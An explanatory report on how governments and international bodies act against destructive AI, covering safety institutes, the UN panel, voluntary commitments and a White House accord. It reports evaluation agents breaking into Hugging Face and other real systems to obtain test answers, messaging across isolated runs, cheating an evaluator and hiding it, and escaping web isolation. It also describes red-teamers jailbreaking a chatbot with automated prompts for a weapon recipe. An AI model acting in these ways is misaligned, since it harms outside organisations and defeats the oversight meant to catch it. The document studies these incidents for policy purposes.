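# Government and International Action Against Destructive AI: The Leaders, Institutions and Mechanisms That Exist

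## What destructive AI means and what governments can do about it

Destructive AI is a loose name for artificial intelligence that kills people on a large scale or disables the systems a society depends on. It covers three dangers. The first is autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. The second is misuse, in which someone directs a system with ordinary uses to do damage. The third is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system that acts on its own. Governments and international bodies have acted against all three, but their powers are very unequal.

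Much of the concern about misuse and loss of control centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can draft a contract, repair software and explain a chemical reaction, all using the same set of learned numbers, called parameters. Developers set these by training the model, which means computers process a huge body of text and adjust the parameters until the model predicts the text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, a common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, but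 lawmakers like it because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

### Three meanings, three cases

A workable way to distinguish the dangers is by who wants the damage. The maker and buyer of a weapon both want it to do damage. In cases of misuse, the user wants the damage, usually against the maker's wishes. Loss of control can cause damage even if nobody wants it.

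A biologist can give a protein-design model a function, such as binding to a virus, and the model proposes amino acid sequences likely to perform it. The same method can yield part of a vaccine or a more potent toxin. Any destructive purpose is the user's, so the danger is one of misuse, like the fraud, cyberattacks and biological threats that UN experts listed in July 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. A laboratory can train this kind of specialist model with far less compute than a frontier model takes, so a rule that applies only above a high compute threshold would miss it. But the user still needs equipment, materials and skill to turn a sequence into something harmful, and governments can intervene at that stage too.

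An armed drone that picks its own targets is a weapon, and it works as intended when it kills. The buyers are usually states, which would have to obey any rules they wrote for such weapons. The drone can also be a case of loss of control if it attacks people its commander never meant to attack and no one can call it back. Many diplomats ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons, meaning that a person understands the use of force and can decide on it or stop it. Their demand is aimed at weapons that could escape control in this way.

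Another kind of destructive AI is an agent that leaves its test environment, even though nobody built it as a weapon or told it to leave. An agent is a program that carries out tasks without a prompt for each step. According to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI warned at the start of July 2026 that there is no scientific guarantee against agents violating their instructions. A large example followed within days.

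### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had moved through part of its production systems over a weekend. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, dates the event to 11 July. The company detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort alarms. Staff reviewed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the entire attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. The company did not know whose agents these were, but the attack looked to it like misuse. It supposed that an attacker was using either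 a hosted model stripped of its safeguards or one that never had any, and it reported the matter to law enforcement.

Five days later OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, said that the agents were its own. They ran on several of its models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, during an internal evaluation (a structured test) of hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work in order to measure their full ability. It said the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports a later finding by Hugging Face that fits this account: the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with such hacking tests. OpenAI added on 28 July that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, and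 that it had deactivated the prototype.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports the chronology that OpenAI researchers gave at a security conference in August. The company started testing the prototype on 7 May. Agents were soon leaving messages for one another inside OpenAI's systems, and on 26 May they first breached part of the infrastructure behind the tests. In early July they overloaded that infrastructure and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, found the compromise, made repairs by 6 July and resumed training, believing it had fixed the problem. Two days later the agents had a new message channel, and the breach of Hugging Face followed. OpenAI connected its evaluation with that breach only when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials found in its own investigation.

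The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 independent experts, devoted its first thematic brief to the incident on 21 September. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes agents that communicated across test runs meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, while no human directed the individual steps. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that permitted it.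 In the same document, the panel declines to predict severe loss of control and says only that stopping these agents does not guarantee that more capable ones can be stopped.

Two of the three conditions are hard to dispute, since OpenAI was trying to draw out the capability and its test network let the agents through. The dispute is about the goal. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sets aside ordinary liability. The July chronology supports their objection, since OpenAI had already found a security compromise and resumed training within days. The panel itself calls neglected cybersecurity practice the immediate lesson. Its graver worry is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what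 they do. Better network security would not by itself fix that, because an agent that hides its cheating also undermines the monitoring meant to catch it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety readings. The two explanations call for partly different government remedies. A regulator can order a company to isolate its tests, but it cannot require a training method that guarantees obedient agents, because none exists yet.

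Other companies then found similar cases. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The review covered more than 141,000 transcripts, and two of the three organisations had not noticed the access until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). A misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left internet access open. The models had been told they were in a simulation without it, and they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Meta disclosed a breach on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by the same firm, according to CBS News'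 *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. These cases are weaker evidence of a misaligned goal than OpenAI's, because they resulted mainly from how the test environments were set up.

Anthropic reported a fourth breach in September, covered in Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a set of milder cases, some of them on US government websites. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that the public learned of it almost two months later, after a newspaper asked about it.

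80,000 Hours, which considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, acknowledges in *'Warning shots' for AI* that none of this caused significant damage. The political effect was larger. Members of the US Congress questioned the industry, and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote a bill to ban superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. The European Union's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of the bloc's powers. On 5 December, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or be delayed until January.

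### What governments can do

Government action against these dangers comes in six kinds, and the Hugging Face incident gives a rough idea of the reach of each.

- Governments can assess AI. Officials, or experts they appoint, test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and they advise on the risks. Assessment stops nothing by itself, and timing matters: a test tied to public release would have missed OpenAI's prototype, which the company never meant to release.
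- They can secure promises. A voluntary commitment is a public pledge that no court can enforce as such. Companies can make one quickly, on matters that no law yet covers.
- They can impose duties, such as reporting accidents or admitting inspectors, with a penalty for breach. A duty needs people to enforce it. When the EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported.
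- They can forbid a kind of system or use outright, which people in the field call drawing a red line. A ban has to fall on something a developer decides to do. No company decides that its agents will escape, so a ban aimed at loss of control must catch an earlier choice, such as building a certain kind of system in the first place.
- They can deny inputs: advanced chips, or the materials for a biological weapon. This can hinder people who would ignore a law. It does little about a company at home that already has its chips.
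- They can agree with other states, in anything from a joint declaration to a treaty. Each party then wants verification, some means of checking that the others are keeping the agreement.

These kinds of government action overlap in practice. A law may require a company to submit to tests, and a treaty that bans something may commit its parties to ban it in national law.

### Binding and non-binding instruments

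Lawyers call the texts through which governments act "instruments". An instrument is binding if someone is legally obliged to comply with it. Statutes are binding, and treaties bind the states that have ratified them. Guidelines, summit declarations and company pledges are non-binding, so compliance depends on concern for reputation, the wish to avoid stricter rules, or informal government pressure. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is not legally binding, although *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump called it morally binding. The difference between binding and non-binding instruments is smaller between states than within them, because no police force can compel a government to honour a treaty.

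Non-binding texts sometimes demand more than binding ones. Under the accord, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That covers the Hugging Face breach, the most widely discussed AI incident of the year. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", but Fischer and Presta point out that its definition arguably excludes this breach, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and no property was seriously harmed. The European Commission's guidance does count cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI had any legal duty to report the breach.

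### Few makers, two countries

Unlike nuclear weapons, which grew out of state programmes, frontier models come mostly from private companies in the United States and China, and many other countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, as UN India's *AI explained* notes. A government with no frontier developer in its country can bargain mainly with access to its market. That gives the EU leverage, but most countries' markets are too small for companies to care about.

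Washington and Beijing can use their courts and police to enforce laws against the companies, but the developer runs the tests, keeps the logs and is the first to decide whether something counts as an incident. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) observes that the companies retain considerable power to define the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny. Governments also face what experts call an evidence dilemma, because they want reliable data before they regulate, but the technology may have changed by the time enough exists. Washington and Beijing each have reason to fear, too, that their own restraint would help the other.

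Governments also cannot recall some models, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM‑5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which is equally available to attackers.

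An AI system can cause harm outside its developer's country. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that AI failures can cross national borders and that no single country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. In Australia, one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox.

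## Public bodies that assess and test AI

Several governments employ researchers to find out what AI models can do, and the United Nations has appointed a panel of experts to assess the scientific evidence on AI as a whole. Neither group can order a company to change a model or keep it off the market, so others have to act on their findings.

Testers examine a particular model, for example by counting how often it succeeds at a hacking exercise or by trying to extract instructions for a weapon. Assessors read other people's research, including test results, and judge how well it supports a general claim, such as that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. A test may take only days, but its result can go out of date with the next model. An assessment stays current for longer, but it can be no better than the studies behind it, and AI companies hold much of the best data.

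### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It is a research organisation inside the government's science department and has no regulatory power. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, puts its staff at roughly 100 and its government funding at £360 million, about $480 million. The funding must cover several years, because an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) implies an annual budget of about $80 million. The highest salary below the senior leadership is £145,000, and many of the staff gave up much higher pay at AI companies.

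The institute can test models before release only because developers agree to share them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but point out that only legislation could require companies to share their models. The companies also decide what other information the institute gets, and according to The Star, its researchers receive none about how the leading models are trained.

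Most of the tests concern cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The institute also studies whether models recognise a test and behave differently during it, which would cast doubt on its other results. Some of its staff form a red team, which plays the attacker. In May 2026 the team asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. It refused, so they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The team also needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. They report such findings to the model's developer, which tries to fix the fault.

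These repairs seem to help. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time the red team needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Needing a few hours of expert work will deter a casual user but probably not an organised group.

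Other tests measure what a model can do when nothing restrains it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to it for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement. One of its tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which takes a skilled human about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI were much faster. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the testers had given Mythos explicit instructions and access, so a real attacker would have had more to do, but that its performance was still improving with more computing power, so the test may not have found its limit.

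In a July evaluation, the AI Security Institute ran a single hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the runs, about 8 per cent, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. That figure comes from one task under deliberately permissive conditions, so it does not indicate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The incident is still awkward for the institute, because it shows that a public laboratory can cause the kind of harm it exists to prevent, and because it came to light a week after OpenAI had explained the Hugging Face breach.

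### The American center

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and was then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before taking its current name. Developers give it access to unreleased models under voluntary arrangements.

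The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States. ABC News reports that it hired a director in April 2026 who lost the job within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence, and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and as long as the reports remain unpublished, outsiders have little way to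 tell whether anyone has softened them.

A September 2025 evaluation published by the center shows what has been lost. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8 per cent. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the center did not need any company's permission. The result also suited the US government, which competes with China, and that is a good reason to want the same openness about unreleased American models.

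The work the center has publicly backed this autumn concerns methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI hopes will help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. In November the center asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Researchers typically measure uplift by giving one group the model and another only ordinary tools, setting both the same task, and comparing the results. This tests the potential for misuse more directly than quizzing the model, but it is slow and needs many volunteers.

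The center cannot delay a release, but the White House may be able to, even though it has no formal power to do so. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, says that the administration asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6 at its launch and had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

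### The dispute over early access

In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the justification "Because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the administration wanted to be sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This second reason makes some sense, since whoever first gets a model that finds unknown software flaws has a chance to fix their own systems.

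The administration soon reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report of 11 October that developers could again share models with Britain before release. The interruption had lasted 17 days. There may also have been an earlier problem, because Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

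*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from that of the AI Security Institute. The committee acknowledges that a British law would also face difficulty, because most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. The institute is not asking for such powers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute's staff do not seek to mandate requirements and hope instead to work with the companies to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

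### The letter of 29 November 2026

Eleven days after the committee's report, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page warning. Burnham published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Its central judgement is that, unless something changes, AI may gain abilities faster than people learn to oversee and control it, which could lead to serious harm.

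They gave several reasons. AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development. Current safety techniques have significant limitations, and there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, also quotes their concern that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may appear only once it is under way.

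The letter also rests on the institute's own measurements. Its testers estimate how long a hacking task would take a human expert, and record the longest tasks that models can complete on their own. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that this length was at first doubling every eight months, that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and that the most capable later models have improved even faster. Doubling every eight months means growing about 2.8 times a year, and doubling every five months means growing about 5.3 times. These measurements are strong evidence about hacking but weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human direction, because research also involves choosing problems and judging results that no automatic check can score.

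De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" about their central judgement. They also called it highly uncertain how far the use of AI in AI development will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. Some of this caution was lost in press coverage. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, attributes to the letter the statement that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations from the letter. Byrne also complains there that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI. This weakens the institute's position,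 because the best evidence for its claim about faster development is held by the companies.

### The network of institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. In November 2024 a group of them held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China has a comparable institute but was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names.

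The members compare methods and sometimes test a model together. The AI Security Institute lists two joint evaluations with its American counterpart in late 2024, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. The American testers gave o1 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45 per cent of them and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent, a difference of four tasks. Two teams with different tests can notice each other's mistakes, which matters when results differ by so few tasks. Britain has since added bilateral arrangements, and in 2026 the institute announced closer work with Australia and a joint statement with Germany.

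### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant partly for the many governments that cannot test frontier models themselves. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 with resolution A/RES/79/325. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel reviews existing research in annual reports and does not run tests. It can also publish shorter briefs between reports, such as the one on the Hugging Face incident. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

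The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, in time for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance. It covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety, and catastrophic risk is only part of it. The panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. This does not establish how much harm will follow, or when. The panel acknowledges the evidence dilemma, which is that clear proof may come too late for governments to act on it. Its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

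People easily confuse this work with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. That report grew out of the Bletchley summit, and its two full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. Britain's institute provides the secretariat. The report covers only general-purpose AI and its risks, in more technical detail than the UN panel, which also weighs benefits and answers to the whole UN membership. Neither recommends particular policies. They share a chair and draw on much the same studies, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were more independent.

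The UN General Assembly approved the AI panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. A common objection is that the procedure politicises science, because the UN secretary-general proposes the experts, governments vote on them, and regional balance counts alongside expertise. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, complicates this objection. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, is not neutral, as he represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He reports that those countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting panel is more independent of governments than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments review drafts and approve the summaries. It is also much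 faster than the climate panel, whose assessments take six or seven years.

So governments had much more influence over who sits on the panel than they have over what it concludes. Oweke's other criticisms seem harder to answer. The panel's briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and four of its 40 members work primarily for large US technology companies. Governments also could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the panel's rules of procedure would be made. For the climate panel, a plenary of all member states decides these rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

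### Does evidence matter without power?

A more basic objection to both the panel and the institutes is that their findings change little, because neither can require anyone to act on them. The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and companies have kept releasing models. The UN panel issued its warning on 1 July, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face ten days later.

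Findings have still prompted people with power to act. After the tests of Mythos, British ministers wrote to businesses across the country, urging boards to prioritise cybersecurity. The day after he received the November letter, Burnham told MPs he would seek international agreement on human control of AI and announced a cabinet committee on the subject, which he will chair. Companies have fixed faults that the testers showed them. Even a regulator with every power the MPs ask for would need people who can tell whether a model is dangerous, and assembling such a team takes years.

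In all of these successes, acting on the evidence required relatively little sacrifice. A company has its own reasons to fix a jailbreak, and a minister loses little by writing a letter. A company would find it harder to act on a test result that gave it reason to hold back a finished model while competitors released theirs. The British institute could then only advise, and the American center, if it reached the same conclusion, might not publish it.

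## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

An AI institute that finds a dangerous fault can only advise the developer to repair it. A government that wants more than this but has no suitable law can ask the company for a public promise. Such a voluntary commitment is not a contract, because courts usually enforce only promises given in return for something, and the company has received nothing for its pledge. So nobody can sue the company merely for breaking its promise, and whether it keeps the promise depends on what else it would lose by breaking it.

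### What can give a promise force

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment gets bad publicity only if someone notices. Journalists can ask a company that promised an external audit to name the auditor, but they cannot easily find out whether its engineers monitor a model during training. Publicity is therefore most effective at enforcing promises to publish something or appoint someone.

Fear of stricter laws is a stronger motive, as long as companies think such laws might pass. President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president would rather work with the companies than regulate them. But the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written for corporate clients, the law firm WilmerHale predicts hearings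 and subpoenas, and expects lawmakers to ask how developers test their models before release.

As a customer, a government can refuse to buy from an AI company that breaks a voluntary commitment, or write the commitment into a purchase contract, which a court can enforce. The White House announced no such condition when it published its accord with six AI companies in September 2026.

A company's promises can also be enforced indirectly, through laws against misleading consumers or investors about its conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and has done so against companies that broke their own privacy policies. State attorneys general have similar powers, and investors can sue a company that misled them about something important. If a developer announced that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards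 when no audit had taken place, any of them could act on that false statement. Their case would be much weaker if the developer had said only that it hoped to arrange an audit, and never did.

WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This warning is sound, though the firm sells that kind of advice. The warning also implies that companies have more reason to keep a promise vague if breaking it could have legal consequences.

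### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made eight commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to run a model. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for model weight security was only 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

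These grades measure disclosure, so a company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it gets no credit. A high score also guarantees little, since OpenAI received one and its agents broke into Hugging Face the following year.

In October 2023, Biden made part of the pledge mandatory by ordering developers to report the results of safety tests on their largest models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left the companies with the voluntary commitments they had made at the previous administration's request.

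At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do this. Four more companies signed later, and all 20 were supposed to have a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research group METR, lists 12 companies that have published one. Elon Musk's company xAI had a draft ready for Paris, missed its own deadline for the final version, and published it in August 2025.

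So most of the companies kept the part that outsiders can check most easily, though some did so late. It is much harder to tell whether any of them would hold back a finished model, because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration also relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June 2026 set up a 30-day window in which developers could show the models most capable of hacking to national security agencies before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch. A series of break-ins by AI agents that summer then led to demands for a more visible response.

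The response came largely from the industry. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea for the accord while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said administration officials also helped shape the text. A week after the dinner, on 29 September 2026, Trump and the executives signed the accord at a White House lunch.

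More than 30 people sat at the table, and six of them signed alongside Trump:

- Sundar Pichai for Google
- Dario Amodei for Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta
- Elon Musk for xAI
- Jensen Huang for Nvidia
- Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended, but their companies did not sign. Both had signed in 2023 and again at Seoul. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes that Microsoft also owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so its absence from the signatories matters more than its own models would suggest. No Chinese developer took part, although one, Zhipu (now Z.ai), had done so at Seoul. Zhipu made the downloadable model that Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack.

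The text is less than 400 words long. Mascellino sets out its four layers of control, which apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned with people's intentions, during both training and deployment. The named risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
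2. **An internal checking team.** Its staff verify that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outside party assesses independently whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the whole arrangement, receive reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they identify.

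The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, observes that the six companies already followed several of the accord's practices. OpenAI had internal controls in July, but the model behind the Hugging Face breach bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. The accord therefore contributes mainly through its other layers, in which people who did not design the controls find out whether they work. All six companies had already accepted the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. The accord is weaker in this respect because it contains no such promise.

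The accord's title is also misleading. On the day of the lunch, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presents this change as the start of a new era. Trump also called on Congress to write the term into law, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, therefore warn readers that the accord's title refers to AI in general.

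### The Super Intelligence Force

After the lunch, Trump told reporters he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports that its assignment is to coordinate the federal government so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect the interests of Americans. So the same officials are expected to restrain the AI companies and help them stay ahead.

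Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock market, so he has experience with company audits. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Department of War, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* points out that he left out Ferguson's FTC, the federal agency best placed to punish a company for a deceptive claim about its own safeguards.

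The Force first acted before it had held an official meeting. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The Force told AI companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but officials have announced no penalty.

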